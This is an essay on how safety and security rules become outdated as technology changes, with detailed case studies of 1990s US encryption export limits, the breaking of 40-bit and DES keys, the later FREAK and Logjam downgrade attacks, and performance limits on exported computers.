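# Safety and Security Rules Overtaken by Technology, and What They Teach About AI

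## How a safety rule becomes obsolete

For much of the 1990s, the United States let companies export mass-market encryption software with little paperwork only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. When officials set the limit, few organisations outside governments had the computers to try them all. Within a few years people could do it with ordinary office computers, but the limit stayed in force.

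Something similar happened to export controls on computers, early internet standards, reactor safety rules and weapons inspection, and legislators and companies are now writing rules for AI that rest on similar assumptions. All of these are safety frameworks, which are sets of rules, standards or commitments meant to keep a technology's harms within accepted bounds. Each rests on a threat model, the assumptions about what can go wrong, who might cause it and with what means. Often, most of these assumptions are unstated. Traffic law, for example, limits how fast a car may go but not how high it may fly, because lawmakers assumed that cars stay on the ground.

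Most frameworks also depend on a proxy, something measurable, such as key length or computing speed, that a rule uses in place of the danger its makers care about. The legal scholar Bennett Moses (2007) explains why in *Recurring Dilemmas*, using the example of a ban on vehicles in a park. Suppose the council wants quiet. A ban on disturbing noise would fit that purpose closely, but visitors and judges would have to argue over what counts as disturbing. "No vehicles" is easier to obey and enforce, but it fits less well because aircraft still fly overhead. The council knowingly accepts that mismatch, but not those that new technology brings later. The ban would needlessly cover a silent car that bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits, and it might not cover a noisy hovercar above the grass.

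### What counts as outpaced

A rule is outpaced when its assumptions were reasonable when it was made, but technical change made them false while it was still in force. In an early American example, a court held in 1842 that a railway worker took on the risks of the job, partly because it thought workers were best placed to look after everyone's safety. That may have been true then, but power brakes and automatic couplers later put the companies in the better position. The companies had little reason to buy this equipment while the ruling protected them from injured workers' claims. In 1890, as Bennett Moses recounts, only 16,287 of 94,787 new freight cars had train brakes. In 1893 Congress required safety equipment and removed that protection from railways that went without it.

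Suppose a town requires jewellers to keep their stock overnight in a safe that can withstand an hour of drilling, tested with the drills on sale at the time. Ten years later, a cheap new drill opens such a safe in four minutes. Technology has outpaced the rule, but three other kinds of failure can look much the same from outside.

Three variations on this story show different failures. In the first, a jeweller goes home with the safe open and thieves empty it. The jeweller broke the rule, so the town needs better enforcement rather than a better safe. In the second, the rule was wrong from the start because the council copied the wrong line from the test results, and the approved safes never lasted ten minutes against any drill, old or new. In the third, the police demonstrate the new drill and the councillors agree that the approved safes are useless, but they leave the outdated rule in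 place for six years because jewellers and safe-makers cannot agree on who pays.

The differences matter because they affect who is responsible and how to fix the rule. Bennett Moses notes that when technology has changed, critics may accuse lawmakers of responding too slowly, but not necessarily of having made a mistake originally.

Real cases are messier than the jewellers' town. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) discusses the Delaney Clause, a 1958 amendment to American food law that banned any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. At the time, carcinogens seemed rare and unnecessary to the food supply. Soon afterwards, research suggested that at least half of all chemicals could cause some cancer in animals at very high doses, and that most natural foods contain traces of potential carcinogens.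 Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts refused to allow it, and Congress did not amend the law until 1996. In his chapter, Marchant presents this as a case of law responding too slowly to science. On the strict definition, the clause is hardly an outpaced rule, because carcinogens were already common in 1958. The assumption behind it looked reasonable but was false from the start, and the law stayed unchanged for decades after the error had become plain.

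### Four kinds of assumption

Some rules use a number as a proxy for danger. Such numbers are easy to check, but they become outdated, often at a rate that can be worked out in advance. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every 12 months, and he afterwards revised the pace to a doubling every 18 to 24 months. If a regulator sets a limit at the performance of the best machine available, and performance doubles every two years, then after ten years the limit will be one thirty-second of the new best, and many ordinary machines will exceed it. The limit can also cover too little, if someone finds a way to do the dangerous thing while staying below it.

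Other rules depend on a trusted group of users. If only a small circle of colleagues can reach a system, its designers can skip many checks. The assumption that users can be trusted fails as access becomes easier and strangers start using the system, even if the system itself has not changed.

Safety engineers often work from a finite list of accidents. Once the builder has shown that the plant survives each one and the regulator agrees, both know they have finished. This method doesn't cover accidents missing from the list, including two listed accidents that happen together. New designs and new ways of operating can create accidents that nobody has thought to add.

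Inspection and control regimes commonly cover a declared set of sites or substances. For example, inspectors count what is in a declared factory, and customs officers look for a named chemical. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a copyright statute that Bennett Moses discusses, was similarly limited in scope. It was meant to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, which at the time involved digital tapes. Its provisions on tape remained sound, but copying moved largely to the internet, where the Act brought copyright owners nothing.

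Rules based on a number and rules based on a list of accidents overlap in practice, since the list usually has numbers in it, but they fail differently. A list can look complete until something happens that is not on it. A number loses its meaning gradually and in public view, so a regulator who relies on one has less excuse for being surprised.

### The pacing problem

The tendency of rules to fall behind technology is called the pacing problem, a term Marchant, Allenby and Herkert used as the subtitle of their book. Marchant describes two dimensions of the problem: many laws treat technology and society as static, and the institutions that could correct those laws are getting slower.

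His example of a static law is the 1990 revision of the US Clean Air Act. Congress imposed heavier duties on states the further they were from meeting the ozone standard then in force, 0.12 parts per million averaged over one hour. This scale assumed that the standard would stay the same, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review it every five years. In 1997 the agency changed both the level and the form of the standard. The scale of duties no longer made sense, and years of litigation and redrafting followed.

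Rules change slowly partly because legislatures often need a crisis before they return to a subject, and members who agree that a statute is out of date may still disagree about what should replace it. Agencies must produce more and more analysis to defend a new regulation in court. Judges follow precedent, and cases take years. In the Microsoft antitrust case, an appeals court was weighing conduct six years old in an industry where, it said, six years seemed like an eternity. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) attributes part of the lag between law and technology to inventions that build on one another and to people who quickly take new tools for granted and expect better ones.

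Marchant calls his own cases anecdotal and admits that scholars dispute how far rulemaking has slowed, and why. Much of his other evidence consists of statements by specialists in nanotechnology, genetics and information technology that the law is behind in their own fields, which shows that this opinion is widely shared. He also concedes that delay can be useful, because law gives people stability and early rules may lock in inferior technology.

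### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described a related dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, change has become slow and expensive. His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered its design and use, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. By the time everyone could see these problems, too much else depended on the car. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) restates this as a choice between early control, which fails because prediction is unreliable, and late control, which fails because the technology has grown rigid.

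The dilemma is about technologies, but it also affects rules in two ways. The makers of an early rule have to choose a proxy while they still know little, and the rule itself can become hard to change. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) calls statutes "sticky" because firms rearrange their business around them and some people come to have an interest in keeping the compliance work. It concludes that legislators are far more likely to err by acting too soon than too late, and should mostly leave new technology to the common law, the body of general principles that judges develop case by case. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) takes the same side, arguing that the future needs protection from the law.

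The objection to hasty statutes has merit, and it is unwise to write a guess into a rule that nobody can repeal. But waiting means choosing the late side of Collingridge's dilemma, when a technology's effects are better understood but harder to control. Lawsuits for damages generally come after someone has been harmed, so they offer little protection when the first accident may be very large.

Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions whose mistakes can be found quickly and cheaply and undone at little cost. Croy replies that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can say how much of it to buy without some forecast of how frequent and serious the mistakes will be. Collingridge had ruled out such forecasts. Croy argues that, for most technologies, ignorance is never that complete. The electric car of 1990 was new, yet people could foresee far more about it than anyone could about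 the car in 1908. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, add that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean.

Experience since 1980 is also evidence against the bleakest reading. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article, finds that over some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, control often lagged and then caught up. For example, regulators began cleaning up cars after manufacturers had put millions of dirty ones on the road. This was possible because new machines often cause harm in familiar ways, and engineers understood exhaust gases even when the engine was new. Control was harder where the mechanism of harm was new, where the risk depended on how people responded to an invention, and where the technology was diffuse and hard to define. The article counts catching up as a success only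 if the damage in the meantime is gradual and reversible.

### Why "law lags technology" is not an explanation

Bennett Moses's more basic objection is that saying law lags behind technology treats each as a single thing at a measurable stage of progress, and she finds nothing in the literature to justify this. She sorts the legal problems that follow technical change into four groups: a need for new rules, uncertainty about how old rules apply, rules that now cover too much or too little, and rules that are no longer justified. Outpaced rules belong mostly to the fourth group and partly to the third. Several of Marchant's examples, such as embryonic stem cell research and preimplantation genetic screening, concern fields that had no comprehensive rules to outpace.

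Before barbed wire reached the American range, some states let a farmer recover for damage by roaming cattle only if he had put up a proper fence. These laws kept the land open for the herds while fencing was expensive. Barbed wire made fencing cheap, so farmers enclosed their land, and laws passed to benefit drovers no longer protected them. The laws had relied on an assumption about the price of a fence that was no longer true. The slogan doesn't explain this case either, because it is hard to say in what sense the law was "behind".

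Fairfield argues in *Runaway Technology* that law can keep up with technology and is often far ahead of it. There are examples to support both this claim and the opposite one, that law lags behind, but both are too general to explain why one rule failed while a neighboring rule held. Explaining that requires identifying the assumption behind the failed rule, the technical change that made it false, and whatever kept people from changing the rule.

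### Three dates

Each case therefore needs three dates: when the rule's makers adopted the assumption, when the assumption became false, and when the rule changed. The lag is the time between the second and third dates.

Under a California statute of 1872, a child born to a wife living with her husband was conclusively presumed to be his unless he was impotent. Litigants began using blood tests as evidence in paternity suits in the 1930s, but the legislature didn't let such tests rebut the presumption until 1980, a lag of forty to fifty years. The length of the lag depends on which technology disproved the assumption. Someone who thought only DNA testing did so would find no lag, because DNA paternity tests arrived after 1980.

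Legislatures record when they pass and amend a law, but no one records when the assumptions behind it fail. The failure may date from the first laboratory demonstration, or from when the people the rule was meant to stop could afford to repeat it, which can be years later. An official admission is poor evidence of the date, since it may come long afterwards. It does show when the rule's makers knew, and technology no longer explains any delay in changing the rule after that.

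## Key-length limits on exported encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the ciphers that protect most computer traffic, the key is a string of ones and zeros, called bits. Each added bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper might have to try. American officials used key length as a rough measure of danger when they decided which encryption software to let companies sell abroad.

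### Encryption as a munition

US law classed encryption products as weapons. They were on the State Department's Munitions List, so companies needed the department's approval to export them. The Commerce Department ran a less strict list for goods with both civilian and military uses. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study that Congress sponsored, describes how the rules for the two lists differed. Officials reviewed a product on the Commerce list only once, had 120 days to decide, and had to consider whether foreign customers could buy an equivalent elsewhere. For a product on the Munitions List, they could take as long as they liked, and the company could not challenge the decision in court. The government also had to review the Commerce list periodically, but not the Munitions List.

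In 1992 the government and the Software Publishers Association, a trade body, agreed that mass-market software could move from the Munitions List to the Commerce list if it used RC2 or RC4, two commercial ciphers, with 40-bit keys. The terms also set a 512-bit limit on keys for public-key encryption, the separate method by which two computers agree on a key. Attackers can use mathematical shortcuts against public-key systems, so these systems need much longer keys for the same protection. The software could not let users change the cipher. To prove that a product complied, the vendor encrypted test data with a key from the State Department and sent back the result. The department published these terms in a newsletter and could change them without asking for public comment.

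Products that met these terms used what people later called export-grade encryption, which companies deliberately weakened so they could sell it abroad.

The council's committee found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was most likely a political compromise. Many outside observers assumed that the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codebreaking agency, would allow the export only of encryption it could easily break. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) similarly describes the 512-bit keys as strong enough for everyday use but weak enough for the US government to break. If that was the reasoning, officials were relying on the NSA having far more computing power than anyone else, and exported software could protect its users only while that remained true.

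After speaking to senior officials, the committee concluded that the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption around the world and to let the government watch and influence what companies were developing, since vendors had to show officials any product they wanted to export. Intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually be able to read less foreign traffic, but they wanted to delay that.

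### What had to be true

The limit made sense only if foreign companies could not supply what American companies were forbidden to sell. By the end of March 1996 Trusted Information Systems, a security company that opposed the controls, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide. It had earlier told the committee of 450 from outside the United States. But many of the products were poor. When the committee read the brochures and manuals for some of them, it found a British product that accepted a one-character key and an Israeli one with a "super-password" supplied by the vendor. American stand-alone products were not necessarily better. It mattered more for the controls that most people did not want a separate encryption program. They wanted a browser or a word processor with encryption built in, and the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose software of that kind from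 a foreign manufacturer.

Before the 1970s, few civilians needed strong encryption. The National Research Council recounts that the most advanced techniques were classified and the commercial market was small. Banks were the main exception, and the rules allowed exporters to sell encryption of any strength for banking and money transactions. Once shops began to take card numbers over the internet, their customers needed much the same protection as bank customers, but the software they used often had only 40-bit keys.

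Export controls also depend on goods that officials can stop at a border. A customs officer can find a box of encryption hardware, but a floppy disk with a cipher on it looks like any other floppy disk, and anyone can send the program over a telephone line. One copy abroad is enough to make any number of others. The committee estimated that hundreds of thousands of people had the skill to download such software. The ciphers RC2 and RC4 were trade secrets, but both had appeared on the internet. An American company could also legally sell a program without encryption to a foreign partner, which would add the encryption and resell the program.

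Officials struggled to say what counted as an export. If someone in Ohio put a program on a server and someone in Norway downloaded it, it was unclear which of them had exported it. In March 1994 the State Department advised one man who asked that posting encryption software might be acceptable if the server admitted only users in the United States and Canada. Alternatively, he could put the software in a directory whose name changed every few minutes, and post the current name in a public file with a notice that the software was only for Americans and Canadians.

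Last, the limit required attackers to have little computing power. People could test this assumption directly, and in 1995 they did.

### The arithmetic of trying every key

That summer Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, took up a public challenge to recover a fictitious customer's name and address from an order sent to Netscape, the browser company, and encrypted with a 40-bit key. Using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines, he found the key in eight days after trying slightly more than half of the possible keys. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in eight days on a single $83,000 graphics computer.

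Neither had suitable equipment, since a general-purpose computer is an expensive way to try keys. The same month, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) calculated in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* what trying keys would cost an attacker who bought the right chips. The Business Software Alliance, whose members wanted to export products with stronger encryption, supported the meeting that led to the report, but anyone can check the calculations.

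A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, and an attacker who tries them one by one will on average find the right one after half of them, or about 550 billion trials. In late 1995, a chip that a buyer could configure for the job tested 30 million keys a second and cost about $400 mounted on a card for an ordinary PC. At that speed, finding a key would take a little over five hours on average. If the card ran continuously for three years, it would find more than 5,000 keys, at about eight cents each.

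A 56-bit key has 16 more bits. Each doubles the work, so the search takes 2^16, or 65,536, times as long. Five hours becomes 38 years. That sounds safe, but the search is easy to divide among many chips, so an attacker with more money finishes sooner. Blaze and colleagues gave these average times for late 1995:

| Attacker's budget and hardware | 40-bit key | 56-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| $400, one off-the-shelf chip | 5 hours | 38 years |
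| $10,000, off-the-shelf chips | 12 minutes | 556 days |
| $300,000, off-the-shelf chips | 24 seconds | 19 days |
| $300,000, custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours |
| $10 million, custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes |

These times also shrink every year. Suppose that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, as the report assumed. If a given budget buys r trials a second today, then after t years it buys r × 2^(t/1.5), and the average time to find a key of n bits is

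2^(n − 1) ÷ (r × 2^(t/1.5)) = 2^(n − 1 − t/1.5) ÷ r.

If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, each doubling weakens a key as much as removing one bit. A 56-bit key has 16 more bits than a 40-bit key, so it would take 24 years to become as easy to search. On this assumption, $400 would buy a five-hour search of 56-bit keys in about 2019.

Designers can use the same rule to work out how many bits to add. Blaze and colleagues estimated that a key needed at least 75 bits to withstand the richest attackers of 1995. There are about 13 doublings in twenty years, which they rounded up to 14 bits, so they recommended at least 90 bits for new systems that had to protect secrets for that long. Encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one, but each added bit doubles the attacker's work.

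The 1992 agreement's 512-bit limit on public keys became outdated even faster than its limit on session keys. *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes in Commercial Applications* (Lenstra and Verheul, 1999) noted that better mathematical methods halved the computation needed to attack these systems roughly every 18 months. The price of computing power also halved over the same period, so the cost of an attack fell to a quarter. A server's public key protects the keys for all its sessions, so an attacker who broke a 512-bit key could read everything that customers sent to that server under it, however long the session keys were.

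### The machine that broke DES

The obvious next step up from 40 bits was 56, the key length of the Data Encryption Standard (DES). IBM designed the cipher, the NSA modified it, and the government adopted it in 1977 for its own unclassified data. It became the most common benchmark for commercial encryption. Some cryptographers thought from the start that its key was too short. Blaze and colleagues recall an estimate from the 1970s that a machine costing about $20 million could find one DES key a day.

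In 1998 US officials were saying that governments could not read messages encrypted with DES, or that breaking one would take months on computer networks worth many millions of dollars. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, built a machine to prove them wrong, and reported that it took less than a year and less than $250,000. The machine was an ordinary PC connected to a large array of custom chips, with more than 37,000 search units in operation, according to Rambus' *DES Key Search*. On 15 July 1998 it won a public contest by finding a DES key in 56 hours, testing about 90 billion keys a second. The previous record was 39 days, set by a network of tens of thousands of computers.

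The foundation was lucky to find this key in 56 hours. At its reported speed of 88 billion keys a second, the machine had searched only about a quarter of the possible keys by then, and an average search would have taken nearly five days. That is still well within the range that Blaze and colleagues had estimated two and a half years earlier for a $300,000 budget, from three hours with custom chips to 19 days with off-the-shelf chips. Most of the money had gone on one-time design work, so a second machine would have cost much less. In January 1999, the foundation and a worldwide team of volunteers searched 240 billion keys a second and found another DES key in under 23 hours (EFF, 1999).

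Cryptographers had long known that someone could build such a machine. Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the key-length report, said the news was how cheaply a small group had done it. Anyone who wanted to build another could buy the foundation's book of complete designs, which the publisher would ship anywhere in the world. The foundation sold the book only on paper, because posting the same pages online might have been a crime under the export rules.

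### How the controls ended

The government had its own plan for strong encryption, called key escrow. Users would get long keys, but someone would keep a copy of each key and hand it over when officials had legal authority to ask. The best-known example was the Clipper chip. The official standard for escrowed encryption used 80-bit keys, within the range of 75 to 90 bits that Blaze and colleagues later recommended. Officials therefore knew roughly how long a strong key had to be, and they were willing to let people have one if the government could get a copy.

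Software companies and their customers resisted the Clipper standard, and Matt Blaze demonstrated weaknesses in the system. Escrow also did little against the people who worried the police most, because a criminal could encrypt a message with another program before putting it through the escrowed one. In August 1995 the government offered a compromise that would raise the limit for easier exports from 40 bits to 64 if the keys were "properly escrowed", so officials could still get access to them.

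The National Research Council's committee reported on 30 May 1996 (Washington Technology, *NRC Recommendations Could Enhance Security*, 1996). It said the government should progressively relax the export controls but not abolish them. It also complained that the rules changed too slowly. Officials had not significantly altered the encryption rules since 1992, and a software company could have released several versions of a product in that time. Even an exemption for people who carried encryption abroad on their own computers, which almost everyone agreed was harmless, took two years from promise to final rule.

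The committee was more cautious about key length than the cryptographers. According to Decius (1996), a contributor to an internet mailing list who summarised the report, the committee advised the government to allow exports of 56-bit DES at once and to raise the limit as computers and codebreaking improved. Four months earlier, Blaze and colleagues had called 56 bits "increasingly inadequate", and the foundation's machine came two years after the report. The advice to keep raising the limit was the valuable part, because a fixed limit of 56 bits would have become obsolete almost immediately.

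Meanwhile, in *Bernstein v. United States*, a professor named Daniel Bernstein was challenging the rules' ban on publishing encryption research on the internet. A cipher, unlike a tank, is a set of instructions that people write about, so a rule against exporting it also restricts what they may publish. O'Reilly, the publisher of the foundation's book, reported in July 1998 that the case was before the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals. Vermeer (2024) says in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that First Amendment cases and legislation reduced the government's ability to enforce the controls.

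The international rules also changed, at first tightening in some respects and loosening in others. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) describes a 1998 change to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among dozens of countries to coordinate their export controls. The change brought strong encryption under control but left shorter keys free, with a limit of 64 bits for ordinary ciphers. American practice also loosened slowly. Until shortly before Lenstra and Verheul wrote in autumn 1999, only banks could get a licence for web servers with American-strength encryption. By then, insurers, medical institutions and online shops could in principle qualify too. But browsers sold internationally still had 40-bit keys, four years after Doligez had broken one.

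In 2000 the European Union abolished its controls on encryption exports between member states, and the Clinton administration then relaxed American controls for those countries and several others. Ruohonen and Kimppa say this effectively ended the old policy, although some American rules on encryption exports remain.

The evidence doesn't support crediting this result to the DES machine alone. Ruohonen and Kimppa repeat a longer list of causes, including the end of the Cold War, commercial demand for computing technology and globalisation. Proof that short keys were unsafe made the old policy harder to defend, but for several years that proof alone did not change the rule.

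### What the controls left behind

Two computers must agree on an encryption method before they can communicate securely. In the 1990s, the designers of SSL and TLS, the protocols that protect web traffic, included export-grade methods so that American software could connect to its exported versions. After the government relaxed the controls, many server operators left these methods enabled to support old software. The methods appeared harmless because modern browsers did not request them.

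In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could request a weak, export-grade key on the browser's behalf. Such a downgrade attack makes two parties use an old, weak method although both support a strong one. The first of that year's two attacks, called FREAK, exploited software bugs that made browsers accept a 512-bit key they had not requested. Virus Bulletin reported in March that more than a third of websites with trusted certificates were vulnerable. Researchers broke a 512-bit key used by the NSA's public website with about $100 of computing.

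The second attack, Logjam, exploited a flaw in the TLS protocol itself. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) explain how it affects Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two strangers agree on a secret over a line that anyone can tap. The server and the browser share a large prime number p and another number g. The server picks a secret number b and sends the remainder when g^b is divided by p. The browser does the same with its own secret, a. Each can then work out the remainder when g^(ab) is divided by p, which becomes their shared secret. An eavesdropper can see the two remainders they sent, but if the prime is large enough, nobody knows a practical way to recover a or b from them.

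Suppose a customer connects to a bank over a café's wireless network that an attacker controls. The browser sends the bank a list of methods it supports. The attacker replaces the list with a request for export-grade Diffie-Hellman, and the bank's server replies with a 512-bit prime and its half of the exchange, signed with the bank's key. The signature does not cover the name of the method, so the attacker can relabel the reply as ordinary Diffie-Hellman and pass it on. The browser verifies the signature and continues with the short prime. The attacker then calculates the server's secret exponent, b, and can read or alter everything that follows.

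This last calculation has to finish before the browser times out. Most of the work depends only on the prime, so the attacker can do it before the connection begins. Adrian and colleagues spent a week on this preparation for each prime, partly using idle time on 2,000 to 3,000 processor cores. After that, the calculation for a single connection took about 70 seconds, and they found ways to keep some browsers from timing out for that long.

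Few operators had chosen their own primes, so a week's work on one prime let an attacker target many servers. When Adrian and colleagues scanned the web in March 2015, 8.4% of the secure sites among the top million domains still accepted export-grade Diffie-Hellman. Of these, 82% used the same 512-bit prime, which had come with Apache, a popular web server program, and another 10% shared a second prime. Two weeks of preparation were enough to attack over nine-tenths of the vulnerable sites, roughly 40,000 in all. The share at risk was higher among mail servers, at 14.8% of those scanned for one common mail protocol, according to the 2015 announcement by Adrian and colleagues. The makers of the main browsers responded by refusing short primes.

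Export-grade encryption also survived outside the web. Vermeer notes that in 2023 researchers found vulnerabilities connected with the same practice in TETRA, a radio standard that police and other emergency services use around the world.

The export rules had also discouraged software designs that would have made the cleanup easier. If a program keeps its encryption in a separate module, engineers can replace a broken cipher without rebuilding the rest, an ability now called cryptographic agility. In the 1990s, officials worried that foreign customers would replace the module with one that used a stronger cipher. One major vendor told the National Research Council's committee that it was reluctant to make its products modular because it feared they would fail the export review.

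### Did the controls simply fail?

There is a strong case that the policy failed. Foreigners who badly wanted good encryption could get it, and major powers made their own. Exported products became easy to break. Although no law restricted what Americans could use at home, they got weaker products too, because companies often preferred to make one version for everybody. Netscape, for example, sold a browser with stronger encryption in US shops, but far more Americans downloaded the weaker one that the company could distribute worldwide. Vermeer also reports some evidence of serious economic harm to the US software industry, and says the dispute left lasting distrust of the NSA.

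Still, officials had set out to delay strong encryption, and they expected it to spread eventually. The National Research Council's committee thought the controls had some success by that standard. American companies accounted for over half of the world's information technology sales, the controls clearly limited what they sold, and few foreign companies offered anything comparable. Most corporate customers would not trust a program from the internet that no established company supported. Vermeer similarly concludes that the controls very likely limited the spread of strong encryption but did not stop determined users. The 40-bit browsers of 1999 are further evidence of delay, since millions of people use whatever encryption comes with their software.

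It is harder to say how much of the delay the controls caused. The committee guessed that the controls and a lack of interest both mattered, and I know of no way to separate their effects. The committee pointed out that few people used encryption in the United States either, where it was legal at any strength, so perhaps most people did not care about it. But the controls had weakened American products too, so we cannot tell from American use how much encryption people would have used without them.

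The controls probably kept a good deal of ordinary foreign traffic readable for several more years, but did much less against the most capable targets. Smaller companies and poorer governments were more likely to buy what was on the market. A large foreign government could develop its own ciphers, and the committee noted that the countries of most interest to American intelligence were also the least likely to worry about pirating American software. The public cannot judge how much this access was worth because the relevant intelligence is secret. Most of the committee's members had security clearances, and they thought the controls did help intelligence gathering but would probably help less over time.

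On balance, the controls kept serving the government's purposes after they stopped protecting customers. Once Doligez had broken the 40-bit key, officials could no longer claim that the limit kept customers' messages safe from everyone except a government. The NSA could still read exported traffic, since a key that a French researcher can break is no obstacle to a codebreaking agency. For the purpose of delay, 40 bits was as useful in 1999 as in 1992. Officials kept the limit because they cared more about these uses than about protecting customers.

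### Three dates for the 40-bit limit

The government adopted the 40-bit limit for mass-market software in 1992, assuming that attackers lacked the computing power to break it. That assumption had failed by the summer of 1995, when Doligez broke a 40-bit key using machines of a kind that, he noted, many people could access. The government substantially changed the rule in 2000, about five years later. For at least four of those years, it had the cryptographers' calculations and the National Research Council's report.

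The second date could arguably be earlier. If the chips in the 1996 report had followed the usual trend of two doublings in three years, $400 would have bought a 20-hour search in late 1992. Lenstra and Verheul's model, which assumes DES was good enough for business until 1982, implies a minimum of about 64 bits for 1992. Against a well-equipped attacker, 40 bits was probably too short when the government agreed to it, which would mean the rule was wrong from the start rather than outpaced, though it was reasonable protection for a few years against people with ordinary office computers. I use 1995 because someone publicly demonstrated the failure that year, but an earlier date would make the government look worse.

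The 512-bit cap was set in the same 1992 agreement and changed on the same date. Lenstra and Verheul thought that keys of this length had become inadequate by 1990, two years before the agreement. The first public factoring of a 512-bit number came on 22 August 1999. In this case the rule change did not end the problem, because tens of thousands of websites still accepted 512-bit keys fifteen years later.

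## Performance limits on exported computers

American officials kept the 40-bit limit on encryption unchanged for eight years. Over roughly the same period, they raised the performance limit on exported computers seven times, and by the end the government's own experts no longer trusted the unit used to measure performance.

Fast computers help governments design nuclear weapons, break codes and develop submarines and aircraft. Until the mid-1980s, companies needed official approval to sell almost any computer to a communist country. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) describes how this requirement became impractical once manufacturers around the world were selling millions of personal computers. Officials had to separate the ordinary computers they could ignore from the powerful ones they still wanted to control.

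In 1991 the Commerce Department began rating computers' performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Manufacturers calculated the rating from a computer's design, mainly the clock rate of its processors, rather than by timing the computer on a real task. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, criticized these rules in several reports. One of them, *Export Controls* (1998), notes that a higher rating meant more raw speed but did not show how fast a given machine would run a given program.

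### Tiers and licences

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Companies could sell any computer to tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, without a licence. They needed a licence to sell computers above 10,000 MTOPS to tier 2, which included countries in Latin America, Africa and Asia. They could sell almost no computers to tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea.

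The difficult tier was Tier 3, which covered 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Sellers could export computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers there without a licence, but the limit was 2,000 for military buyers and those connected with weapons of mass destruction. Sellers had to decide which kind of buyer they were dealing with, often without information that only the government had. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) recounts that a Sun Microsystems computer reportedly turned up at a Chinese army research institute in 1997, after a Hong Kong distributor had sold it without a licence.

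Commerce approved 395 licences in 1995 and 42 in 1997. Congress then tightened the rules with a law of November 1997 that required companies to tell Commerce about any planned sale above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Officials had ten days to object. Whenever the President raised the limit, he had to report to Congress on whether other countries could supply such computers, all their potential military uses, and how those uses would affect national security. Congress wrote the law in MTOPS, which later made the unit hard to replace.

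### A floor and a ceiling

The 1996 limits drew heavily on a Stanford University study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, which the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned. The study gives three conditions for controlling exports of fast computers. Some important military problems must require the computers, countries of concern must have the skill to use them, and officials must be able to keep those countries from getting them.

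A sensible limit lies between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the performance of the most powerful computers that officials cannot realistically control, because too many dealers sell too many of them. The ceiling is the performance needed for the least demanding military application above that floor. If no important military application needs more performance than the floor, the limit has no purpose.

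In mid-1995 Goodman and colleagues estimated the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They found that one group of military research tasks required about 7,000 or more, and that a group of military operations, such as defence against anti-ship missiles, required about 10,000 or more. These figures made 7,000 a defensible limit. But they expected the floor to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, which would put both groups below it. They advised the government to review the limit at least once a year and warned that MTOPS was becoming a less reliable way to identify the computers that mattered.

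GAO objected that the study had no data showing that computers at its floor could not be controlled, and that it had not examined what countries such as China could do with them. The study's principal author said the government lacked the information needed to examine this. Officials also could not explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000, well below the study's floor.

GAO found that American companies and their subsidiaries dominated foreign sales, and that their few foreign competitors worked under similar controls. Commerce replied that this was a Cold War view, since computers now moved easily through a global market. Commerce had a point, because a weapons laboratory can use a resold American computer as well as a foreign one. But the study only assumed that such resales would happen, and did not calculate the cost of preventing them.

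### Seven rises in eight years

Despite the advice to review the limits every year, the administration did not change them again until July 1999. By that October, a single Motorola or AMD processor exceeded 2,000 MTOPS, so a company needed a licence to sell a one-processor computer to a military buyer in China. President Clinton had by then ordered a review every six months, according to the White House's *Statement by the President* (2000), and the limits soon rose again.

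The table gives the limits for civilian buyers in what became tier 3. From August 2000 the same limit applied to military buyers.

| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | Multiple of the previous limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 (starting point) | 195 | – |
| 1993–94 | 1,500 | 7.7 |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 4.7 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 |
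| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counts seven revisions to the limit and a nearly thousandfold increase over eight years. The limit rose from 195 to 190,000 MTOPS, doubling every 9.7 months on average. If it had doubled every 18 months, the rate that the cryptographers of 1996 assumed for computing power, it would have risen only fortyfold, to about 7,900 MTOPS.

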